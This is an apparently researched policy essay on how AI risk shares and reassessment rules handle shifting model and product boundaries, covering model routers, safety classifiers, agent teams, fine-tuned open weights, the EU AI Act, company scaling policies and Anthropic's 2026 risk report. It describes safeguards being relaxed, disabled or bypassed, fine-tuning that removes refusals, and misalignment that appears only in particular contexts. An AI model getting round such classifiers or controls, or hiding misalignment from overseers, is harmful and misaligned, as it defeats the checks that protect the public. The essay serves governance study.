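*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

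Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 were too low as well. He expected models to score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but by September they had reached 94 percent. Forecasters also underestimated revenue, a rough guide to exposure. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

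Forecasts in an earlier survey were more accurate. Epoch AI compared the survey's forecasts for the end of 2025 with the actual results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent and the best score was 40.7 percent, already above what Todd had expected for a year later. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the forecast was 60 percent and the result, after a later correction, was 72.6 percent. The largest error was on the hacking benchmark Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Hacking is one of the fields where misuse is most dangerous, so good average accuracy does little to reassure a regulator.

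Todd's comparison covers one period and only the forecasts he chose to score. A single general acceleration in that period would make nearly all the forecasters look too cautious, so the comparison is weak evidence that forecasts will be too low again. Adding a fixed correction to future forecasts could overshoot.

Company leaders were the most accurate group, but Todd suggests that a reader would have done well to assume that whatever they expected within six months would take between six and eighteen. If risk doubles every six months, that one-year range makes the risk on any given date uncertain by a factor of four. A regulator could cover the range by reserving part of the total risk target for forecast errors, but the individual shares would then have to be smaller from the start.

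## Cases in which the boundary between model and product moves

Even with a perfect forecast of AI progress, a regulator would have to decide what each risk share applies to. An airplane type remains the same product for decades, but the company behind an AI product can swap its model, combine it with other models or give the weights away. In each of four cases from 2025 and 2026, something outside the original model affected the risk.

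### A router that picks the model

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the name covered several models. According to OpenAI's system card, a safety document, a fast model answered most questions in ChatGPT and a slower reasoning model handled the harder ones. A router chose between them based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, whether it required tools, and whether the user gave instructions such as "think hard about this". Users who reached their usage limit got smaller versions of the models. OpenAI kept training the router on new data, including how often users switched models themselves.

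The more dangerous abilities were in the reasoning model. As a precaution, OpenAI treated it as highly capable in biology and chemistry and added safeguards. But the router affected how many people used it. Within days of the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the share of free users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from less than 1 percent to 7 percent, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7 to 24 percent.

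Suppose, for illustration, that a message to the reasoning model is ten times as likely to cause harm as a message to the fast one. If the router raises the reasoning model's share of traffic from 1 to 7 percent, the average risk per message grows by about half (from 1.09 to 1.63 times the fast model's risk), although neither model has changed. The average risk could instead fall if the reasoning model is better at recognizing harmful requests.

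OpenAI controls both models and the router, so it can measure a change in how messages are routed. If each model has its own risk share and OpenAI counts messages by model, the counts will show the reasoning model's exposure rising. The rise will go unnoticed if GPT-5 as a whole has one share and its estimate is based on the average risk per message at launch.

### One class of model with two sets of safeguards

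Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both from June 2026, belong to the same class of model but had different safeguards and access. Anthropic offered Fable 5 for general use, with classifiers that pass cyber requests to Opus 4.8.

The hacking ability comes from the weights, but the difference in risk between the two products comes largely from the classifiers and access rules. Anthropic controls both. Suppose the classifiers miss 1 percent of dangerous requests, and an engineer relaxes them slightly because they block too many harmless ones. If they then miss 2 percent, twice as many dangerous requests reach the stronger model.

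A risk share attached to the weights would not change when Anthropic adjusts the safeguards, because the weights stay the same. Testing only one of the products would not help much either, because Fable 5 has many users and a low risk per cyber request, while Mythos 5 may have few users and a high risk per request. The total risk is the sum of both, so an assessor needs separate figures for each product and a new estimate whenever the safeguards change.

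### Thousands of agents working as one system

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. If all of them worked the whole time, they did 880,000 hours of work, or about a hundred years for a single agent.

A proof about fluids is harmless, but a similar team of agents could plan a cyberattack. The team is more powerful than one agent because software divides the work and combines the results, and because there is money to run so many copies. OpenAI controlled both the software and the money in this case. A customer with a large enough budget could build something similar on a rented model.

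Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) note in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that at least one leading developer already relies heavily on teams of agents in its products. They doubt that a system of dozens or hundreds of small models is less dangerous than one large model just because each small model took less computing power to train.

The usual formula, probability per use times number of uses, does not work well for such a team. Suppose an attack requires a hundred years of work and a single agent has no chance of completing it. If an assessor counts the team as 10,000 separate uses, they multiply 10,000 by zero and find no risk. Counting the whole run as one use is better, but then the probability must come from a test of the team. A share based on tests of single agents would reflect at most the extra usage. Team size is not a reliable guide either, since agents can duplicate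 each other's work or repeat the same mistake.

### Weights that another company changes

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. A month later Perplexity, an American search company, released R1 1776, a version it had fine-tuned to answer questions on topics censored in China. Perplexity said the training data contained about 40,000 prompts. It published the new weights and sold access to the model through its own service.

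This change probably had little effect on catastrophic risk, and many users would call it an improvement. But the same method can make a model stop refusing requests about weapons, and the fine-tuned Qwen model in the hacking experiments had also become more capable.

DeepSeek supplied most of the model's ability, while Perplexity controlled the new behavior and its product. DeepSeek could not undo the change or count Perplexity's users. A risk share assigned to R1 would therefore not account for the new behavior or the new exposure unless Perplexity reported them. If a customer instead fine-tunes a model through the developer's service, the weights stay on the developer's computers, and the developer can inspect the result or shut it down.

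### The European line between models and systems

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes a general-purpose model from an AI system, an application built around one or more models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain who is responsible for each. A company that develops a model and supplies it to others in the EU is the model's provider, while one that builds the model into a product and sells that product may be the system's provider, which has different duties.

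The strictest duties for models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers can show they meet these duties by following a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose safety chapter comes from working groups led by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues.

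The safety chapter covers models with systemic risk, not AI systems, but providers who sign it agree to consider the system architecture, other software and computing power that users can foreseeably combine with the model. Their list of possible risk sources includes access to tools, the ability to run many copies in parallel, the number of users and interactions with other AI models. Their tests must match the scaffolds and tools they expect in real use and the skills of the people likely to misuse the model.

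Samwald and colleagues also define "model" broadly. In a risk assessment, the word generally means all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. A provider therefore could not assess only the well-guarded version. The provider must also leave a safety margin for later capability gains and for abilities that testers failed to bring out.

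A provider that follows these rules carefully would include its own router, classifiers and teams of agents in its assessment. It is less clear how far the rules extend to other companies' products. Signatories must consider what is "reasonably foreseeable", and they must document how products use the model, but only as far as they know. DeepSeek could have foreseen that someone would remove R1's refusals, but it could hardly have foreseen which products would contain the modified model or how many people would use them.

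There is a practical case for drawing the boundary at the model. CSET (2025), a policy research center at Georgetown University, argues that training a frontier model costs so much that developers are unlikely to make a separate one for each jurisdiction. European rules for models could therefore improve safety elsewhere. The argument is weaker for safeguards outside the model's weights, since a developer can run a classifier in one country and leave it off in another.

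### The one-third compute test

The law also has to decide when a changed model becomes a new one. The European Commission considers that a model's life begins with its large pre-training run and that any later changes by the original provider belong to the same model. On this view, GPT-4o would have remained one model through all its updates. The law firm Orrick, in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), reads the Commission's guidelines the same way and adds that the compute threshold for a new model applies only when another company changes the model.

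This broad definition has a clear advantage for a risk share, because a developer could not obtain a second share by fine-tuning its model and renaming the result. But the share would stay with the same legal object while almost everything that determines that object's risk changed, so it would be only as reliable as the latest assessment. The Commission does expect providers of models with systemic risk to keep assessing them throughout the model lifecycle.

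A different rule applies when another company modifies the model. That company becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of when this happens, the Commission compares training compute:

C_mod > C_orig ÷ 3

C_orig is the compute used to train the original model, and C_mod is the compute used to modify it. Companies that modify a model often don't know C_orig. If they also can't estimate it, they use a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

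The Commission chose a relative threshold because adding the same amount of new data takes more computing for a large model than for a small one. Companies that modify small models would have found a fixed threshold harder to reach. The Commission expects a modification above the one-third threshold to change the systemic risk in ways the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen. This implies that the original provider remains largely responsible for anticipating smaller modifications.

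Perplexity's version of R1 was far below the threshold. DeepSeek had trained the underlying model on 14.8 trillion tokens, and each token takes about as much compute to process in fine-tuning as in the original training. The one-third threshold would therefore be about 4.9 trillion tokens. Even if each of Perplexity's 40,000 prompts came with an answer of 10,000 tokens, the total would be 400 million tokens, about 1/12,000 of the threshold.

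Small modifications can still matter a great deal. Toolformer's fine-tuning used about a five-hundredth of the compute needed to reach the one-third threshold, yet on some tests it helped more than a twentyfold increase in training would have. Modifications can also add up. If three companies modified a model in turn, each using 30 percent of the compute already spent on it, the total would more than double (1.3³ ≈ 2.2) without any of them crossing the threshold.

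A scaffold cannot meet the test at all. The Commission counts the compute that goes into updating a model's parameters and, for models with systemic risk, other work that improves the model before deployment, such as generating training data. A company that only writes software around finished weights does no training, so C_mod is zero, and zero is never more than a third of C_orig. The guidelines do not discuss this case, but the result follows from the definition. The same is true of a router between unchanged models or a team of 10,000 agents. (Training the router itself would take some compute, but that does not modify the models behind it.)

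The Commission could answer that one third of the original compute is only an indication, and that what matters is whether the model has changed significantly. That leaves some room to cover a dangerous fine-tune that uses little compute. It helps less with scaffolds, because the underlying rule also concerns modifications of the model, and a scaffold doesn't change the model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is firmer than the guidelines. It describes modifiers as becoming providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute.

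The table shows how the rules treat different changes to a model that is already on the market:

| Change | Same model? | Who is responsible for the model? |
|---|---|---|
| The original provider fine-tunes it | Yes | Original provider |
| Another company fine-tunes it with less than a third of the compute | Normally yes | Original provider |
| Another company modifies it with more than a third | Normally no | The modifier, for the modified model |
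| Another company builds a scaffold or product around it | Yes | Original provider; the other company may answer for the system |

In its guidelines, the Commission acknowledged that training compute is an imperfect measure of what a model can do, but accepted it because it wanted a test that many small companies could apply cheaply. It expected few modifications to meet the threshold in 2025 but thought more might later, and it left room to change the approach.

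The EU does not appear to have changed its test for companies that modify models so far. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary of the amendments that took effect in July 2026, lists new deadlines and a ban on "nudifier" apps but no new rule for these companies. The summary gives two different 2026 dates for the guidelines on general-purpose models, whereas the Commission's page dates them to July 18, 2025. The discrepancy could reflect a reissue or a mistake. The summary's threshold of 10²³ operations matches the 2025 text.

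The Act's duties generally begin when a provider places a model on the market, so they may not apply to a large run inside the developer's own company. However, the Commission counts a model as on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns that the Act may cover models that a company never releases. It is uncertain whether the Act would cover a research project such as the Navier–Stokes run.

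### Regulating the developer as a whole

If models and products keep changing, a regulator could attach the duties to the company instead. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose this for the largest AI developers. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. The amount is only an illustration.

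They see a frontier AI developer as more like a bank than a drug maker, because the safety of its products depends on continuous monitoring and on how it handles its systems, staff and secrets. A drug stays the same after it leaves the factory, so it makes sense to approve each drug. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight if the bank manages its risks badly, so much of financial regulation applies to the institution.

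Training compute stopped being a good guide to a model's abilities. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That month OpenAI released o1 and the smaller o1-mini, which reason before they answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that o1-mini almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold, although it outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

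Under their approach, a developer would report at regular intervals on major new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in any of its systems. It might also have to report big decisions made between those dates, regardless of whether it described them as new models, updates or new scaffolds.

Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss regulation in general and do not propose risk shares, but their idea is easy to apply to them. If OpenAI held one share for all its activities, the share would cover GPT-5's router and the 10,000 agents. Anthropic's would cover both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Such a share would also cover combinations of models. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer has a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it. Each may be fairly safe alone, but the two together could be dangerous.

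A developer would gain nothing by splitting one model into several to multiply its equal share, but it could try splitting the company instead. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that courts and regulators already have ways to deal with this, such as treating companies under common control as one. They also expect evasion to be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier.

Someone would still have to estimate each product's risk and add up the results, accounting for any overlap. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that measuring capabilities and risks would remain difficult. Their proposal has the real advantage of removing the need to decide where one model ends and another begins, but without reliable estimates, a company-wide share would be no easier to enforce than a share for each model.

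The proposal works less well when another company adds the risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan assume that frontier developers will build and control most of the widely used systems, at least for the foreseeable future. A company that downloads weights and fine-tunes them may spend far less than $1 billion. A company that builds only scaffolds might stay outside the law however much it spends, because the sample wording counts only work intended to develop or train models.

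Suppose five frontier developers each hold 20 percent of the total risk target and use their full shares. If thirty smaller companies build products on downloaded weights and each adds risk equal to 1 percent of the target, the total reaches 130 percent, even though every developer is within its share. Counting the extra risk against the original developers' shares would give them a reason to be careful about releasing weights, but they could not reduce the risk from copies that others already had.

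Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer for dangerous systems behind the frontier. They think a second set of company rules might work if only a manageable number of firms built such systems, but doubt that the number would stay manageable. Strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models could threaten personal liberty, and might fail without close international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, which would reduce the harm from an attack no matter whose model or product the attacker used.

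## What company policies and laws require when a model changes

European law distinguishes models from systems to decide who is responsible for each. Separate rules determine when the responsible company must estimate the risk again. For frontier models, these rules come from the developers' own policies, the EU's voluntary Code of Practice and California's SB 53. For medical AI, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) instead approves specified changes before the maker carries them out.

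The table compares seven sets of rules. Anthropic appears twice because it replaced the triggers in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* between Version 2.2 (2025) and Version 3.4 (2026). The OpenAI entry refers to its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, and the Google DeepMind entry refers to its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

| Rules | What the company assesses | What triggers reassessment | How often | Margin | Numerical risk share |
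|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Each notably more capable model | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of better elicitation | As triggered | "Headroom" of no set size | None |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | All public models and some internal ones | A much more capable public model, or a riskier internal one | Every 3 to 6 months | None specified | None |
| OpenAI | Each frontier model or major agent system | A new model, an unexpected gain or a changed deployment | No fixed interval | None specified | None |
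| Google DeepMind | Frontier models, against critical capability levels | A test score above an alert threshold | "Regularly" | Alert comes before the critical level | None |
| EU Code | Each systemic risk of a model, and its overall risk | Trigger points, material changes, incidents | 6 months for top models, 12 for the framework | Required, but of no set size | None |
| SB 53 | New and substantially modified frontier models | The developer's own criteria | Framework yearly, internal use about quarterly | None specified | None |
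| FDA change plans | Specified future changes to a device | Any significant change outside the plan | As changes occur | Test limits written into the plan | None |

### Anthropic's change from triggers to reports

Under version 2.2, Anthropic ran preliminary tests to see whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had assessed in full. A model counted as notably more capable if it met either of two conditions. One was a fourfold increase in effective compute, meaning the model did as well on the relevant tasks as the older one would have done with four times the training compute. Effective compute is nearly the same unit as the compute-equivalent gain in the scaffold studies.

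The other condition was six months of accumulated fine-tuning and elicitation, including better prompts and scaffolds. Anthropic used calendar time because it could not measure the gains themselves. Davidson and colleagues found that a single enhancement often improved performance as much as increasing training compute 5 to 20 times. The two conditions were therefore poorly matched, since one good scaffold could add more than a fourfold gain in a week, while the six-month condition might not require a new assessment for months. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could order one sooner.

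In the full assessment, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a dangerous capability threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Testers used versions without safety training and assumed that attackers could fine-tune the model and build scaffolds for it. They left a safety margin in case someone stole or modified the model in the following months, and they informally forecast how much its scores would rise before the next round of testing. If Anthropic could not show that the model was far enough below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it and strengthen the safeguards. If interim safeguards were impossible too, it had to withdraw the model from use or, if the danger was theft, delete the weights.

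The first version of the policy, from 2023, was more exact. It required new tests after three months of such improvements, rather than six, and a sixfold buffer in effective compute. A model's effective compute could therefore grow fourfold between tests and still leave a factor of 1.5 for anything the testers had missed.

Anthropic could not keep to these numbers. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late, that some of them lacked basic elicitation techniques, and that the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. The buffer problem mattered more than the delay, which was trivial. Even with full access to its own models, Anthropic could not predict a buffer with confidence, and it concluded that the science was not ready for a margin set in units of capability. It also found that testing every three months left its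 teams too little time to improve the tests.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the two triggers with regular risk reports. Under version 3.4, each report must cover every publicly deployed model. It must also cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than models in earlier reports. At a minimum, these include any internal models that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. For each threat, Anthropic estimates the risk that remains after its safeguards, then gives an overall assessment.

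This scope handles moving boundaries better than a test of one set of weights. A report has to describe the safeguards on each model, so Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would count as different risks. The new policy has no automatic consequence. Instead, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the benefits justify the risk.

Anthropic must produce a separate analysis between reports in two cases. One is the public release of a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analyzed in public. The other is a finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research, after which Anthropic has 30 days to publish. Its April 2026 risk update for Mythos Preview is one such analysis. Smaller changes to safeguards can generally wait for the next report, although Anthropic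 has committed to trying to keep lasting changes from raising the risk much.

Version 3.0 required a report to cover the public models in use when the report was published. Version 3.4 allows a coverage date up to 30 days before publication, so that staff can check the report properly. Reports are six months apart, so the latest full assessment can be seven months old.

### Five versions in less than five months

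The policy that governs the risk reports changed four times between the first report and the second, about once every five weeks. Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, and versions 3.1 to 3.4 followed on April 2, April 29, May 26 and July 8.

Several of the changes clarified the policy or expanded outside oversight. The April 29 version, for example, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request external reviews of the reports. But two revisions changed the thresholds for what counts as dangerous.

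In version 3.0, the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons applied to models that could "significantly help" capable groups to make them. Since May, it has applied to models that can "functionally substitute" for the experts whose scarcity is the main obstacle. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's August report finds that its models do not meet the new threshold but acknowledges that they may give such groups significant help. That help might well have been enough to meet the old threshold.

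Anthropic's July revision concerned the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold is a doubling in the rate of progress that is plausibly due to automating AI research with AI. Anthropic added that a constant or slowing rate would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It reasoned that such a trend might continue unchanged, whereas the threshold should mark the start of runaway acceleration. The revision took effect one week before the August report's coverage date.

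In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz accepts that a company may sometimes have good reasons to loosen a rule, but he wants a much higher bar for doing so when a model may be about to cross the threshold. Anthropic argues that the old wording did not track the real danger, and that a badly drawn threshold does not protect anyone. Both points seem right, but "below the threshold" means something different in the August report than it did in the February one.

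### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The other two developers also began with fixed multiples. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, required new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The 2025 versions of both frameworks omit these multiples.

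OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 applies to every frontier model the company plans to release and to any agent system that substantially advances the frontier, including important agents used only internally. It also covers smaller updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability, and significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model if the old reports on its capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply. OpenAI's examples of such changes are fine-tuning access, the release of weights and major new features. A new scaffold could therefore require reassessment without any new training, but someone at OpenAI has to notice that the old reports no longer apply.

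Google DeepMind defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. In its early-warning evaluations, testers set an alert threshold below each level, so that a model should trigger the alert before it can reach the level between two rounds of tests. The gap between the threshold and the level is a safety margin, which must be larger if models improve faster or the company waits longer between rounds. A break in the trend, like the one in OpenAI's pretraining loss, would make the margin too small. Since September 2025, the company has extended its safety reviews from public launches to large internal deployments.

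All three companies replaced numbers that outsiders could check with conditions that require judgment. The new rules are more adaptable, since a rule based on a fixed multiple of compute would miss a new scaffold. But they make it harder for outsiders to tell whether a company has skipped a reassessment.

### The EU's safety margin and update rules

The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice has the most detailed triggers. Under Measure 1.2, companies that sign it run lighter tests, such as automated evaluations, throughout a model's life at trigger points they choose and justify themselves. A trigger point can be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development, wider user access, more computing per task or new tools. The last three can raise the risk even when the weights stay the same. A worrying result leads to a deeper assessment, and companies must do a full one before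 they put the model on the market.

Under Measure 1.3, a company must review its safety framework, the document that sets out its procedures, every 12 months after placing a model on the market. It must do so sooner if it has reason to think that the framework is no longer adequate or that the company is not following it. Possible reasons include serious incidents and material changes in a model's capabilities.

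Measure 4.1 contains the safety margin. A company sets measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk, mostly in terms of capabilities, and decides whether the risk is acceptable with a margin included. The margin must allow for three kinds of error:

- changes in the source of the risk, such as capability gains after the assessment
- faults in the assessment, such as poor elicitation or a record of inaccurate estimates
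- safeguards that fail because someone gets around them or turns them off

These closely match the problems in the cases described so far. The ARC-AGI-3 harness hid abilities that GPT-5.6 Sol already had, and users can obtain new abilities from a model months after its release. The Code requires a margin appropriate for the risk but does not specify its size, so two companies could choose margins of 2 and 20 for the same risk and both claim to comply.

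Measure 7.2 may be the most valuable rule for keeping an estimate valid, because it requires a company to write down what would trigger a reassessment before it has a commercial reason to overlook those triggers. In its model report, the company must explain why the risk is acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. For the coding assistant, such a condition might be customers running three times as many tasks, or a new scaffold that lets the assistant work overnight without supervision.

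Under Measure 7.6, the company must update the report if it has reason to believe that the explanation has been seriously weakened. This can happen when one of the explanation's stated conditions comes true, when the model receives further post-training, more tools or more computing per task, or when people change how they use the model or build it into products. Serious incidents and better evaluation methods also count. If the company makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before the change reaches the market. OpenAI deliberately changed GPT-4o through post-training in April 2025 and expected the effect to be subtle. Under this rule, the main question would have been whether that expected effect was material.

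A company must also update the report for each of its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip an update if, for example, the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools have not changed, or if a more capable model will replace it within a month. The first exception does not depend on exposure, so a company whose unchanged model gained ten times as many users would have to update the report only if it decided that the model's use had changed materially.

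### Modified models in California

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also review their safety frameworks at least once a year and publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

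California's law does not define a substantial modification. Each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether a change is big enough to count as one. A developer could set a sensible test that includes new tools and scaffolds, or a narrow one that counts only large training runs. The EU's one-third compute test is more uniform but does not count scaffolds.

Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. This is the only part of the law that requires anything like regular reporting on the risk itself. The summaries could cover a model like Anthropic's unreleased Model 2, which the company would not have to include in a transparency report until it deployed the model.

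### Changes to medical AI approved in advance

The FDA faced a problem with medical devices similar to the one in frontier AI. A maker normally needs a new approval for a significant change, but software that learns from data improves through frequent retraining. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to accept predetermined change control plans, and the agency published final guidance for AI devices two years later.

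In a plan, the maker lists the changes it intends to make, explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each change, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the maker can make the listed changes without another application. The maker must not release a change that fails its tests, and a significant change outside the plan needs a new review.

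Suppose a company sells software that finds signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from a new brand of scanner, as long as the new version still finds at least 95 percent of strokes in a fixed set of test scans and raises no more false alarms than before. The company could then release several updates in a year. It could not use the plan to make the software diagnose tumors, because that would be a new intended use.

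The method works because the maker can say in advance what will change and which test would reveal harm, so the FDA recommends keeping the list of planned changes short and specific. It also asks makers to assess the combined effect of all the changes as well as each one alone, which addresses small increases in risk that add up.

Some changes to frontier models would suit such a plan. For example, a developer could get approval to adjust a classifier as long as it still caught a stated share of dangerous requests in an agreed test. It would be very hard to write a plan for the next model version, because nobody can list its abilities in advance. A general scaffold would also be hard to cover, because it may help with tasks that no tester thought of. A general-purpose model also lacks the stated purpose that medical software has.

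### What the policies leave out

The companies' written rules have scored poorly in outside assessments. Stelling and colleagues, of the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on standard practice in high-risk industries, and the results ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practice from all twelve would have reached only 52 percent. Nearly all the companies lacked quantitative limits on risk, clear points at which they would pause development, and a systematic search for unknown risks.

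These scores depend on the choice of criteria, and a young industry will do badly against standards that aviation and nuclear power developed over decades. The scores also measure what companies wrote down, not how safe their models were, and they predate Anthropic's risk reports. Still, the lack of a search for unknown risks mattered in practice.

### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14 with a coverage date of July 15, is the second under the new policy. It covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic rated the risk from all three as low.

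The misalignment analysis resembles the sum behind a risk share. As Mowshowitz describes it, Anthropic separates misalignment that it knows about, unknown misalignment that would show up across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. For each, the risk is

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × fraction of harm that safeguards do not prevent

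Mowshowitz accepts the formula as correct accounting but doubts that anyone can measure its terms. Anthropic describes these terms with words such as "low" and "very unlikely", which cannot be added up, so readers cannot tell whether three "very low" risks are together very low or merely low.

The report does give rough numbers for novel biological weapons. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic puts the chance that a given well-resourced group attempts such a weapon at 1 to 10 percent, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1 to 10 percent, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or not, at 5 to 20 percent per decade. Multiplying these gives a range of 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500 for a single group. He reports an overall range of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would follow if there were about ten such groups.

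The top of that range is 400 times the bottom. If a regulator set a limit of 1 in 1,000 per decade, the low estimate would be a twentieth of the limit and the high estimate 20 times the limit. Mowshowitz thinks several inputs are too low, particularly the chance of accidental release. Publishing the numbers is progress because outsiders can now dispute each step, but the numbers are too uncertain to show whether a developer is within its risk share.

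#### Eleven months without classifiers

The report describes an access-control failure. Since May 2025, Anthropic has released models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web, quoting the report, says these classifiers did not run until April 2026 on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate the answers. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Mowshowitz, who also read the report, gives the same figures.

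Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many contractors had not gone through checks that could have stopped even a less sophisticated attacker. After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message that people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and another 378 from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and a sample of the others, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

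Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but it now rates the risk its models posed in February as low, up from the "very low" it published at the time. The February report had not treated the feedback platforms as a possible source of risk. Anthropic also believes the discovery implies "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

This was a missing term in the sum of the risk shares. Neither of Anthropic's triggers for an extra analysis would have revealed it, because no new model caused it and no capability had jumped. A regulator who had divided up a total in February would have used an estimate that was already wrong. The correction took about six months. In one sense periodic reporting worked, because the company had to re-examine its earlier claims and publish the result.

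Access to models can change suddenly. In a smaller failure, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April and contained it within 90 minutes.

The misalignment rating, by contrast, rose because of recent cybersecurity incidents, which Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) mentions. According to The Next Web, Anthropic thought its own arguments probably still supported the old rating of "very low". Both ratings changed because of new information about models already in use, not a measured rise in capability.

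#### Outside checks

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research center GovAI, welcomes the risk reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Version 3.4 requires an external review if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and has redactions that would keep outsiders from judging the risk. It otherwise requires one only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it, which the Trust had not done when the August report came out.

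METR reviewed two parts of the August report anyway. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Anthropic also supplied extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

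That disagreement matters because the threshold determines which safeguards Anthropic recommends and whether heavy redactions make an outside review mandatory. METR published its finding on November 5, almost four months after the coverage date. At the recent pace of releases, a developer may have replaced its best model by the time an outsider finishes checking the assessment.

### Whether any rule reapportions a total

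All of these rules require a company to reassess its own models or products, but none requires anyone to redivide a total among several sources when one estimate changes.

The EU Code's wording comes closest. Under Measure 4.1, a company must decide whether each systemic risk and the overall systemic risk are acceptable. But "overall" refers to the risks of one model, and the Code sets no total for all the models on the market. Every developer could therefore judge its own model's risk acceptable while the models' combined risk exceeded what society would accept.

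Anthropic's reports are broader, covering all the company's public models and including an overall assessment. Anthropic also acknowledges in its policy that the level of catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. Version 3.4 therefore separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow those recommendations if others don't. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by comparing its risk with that of its competitors, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

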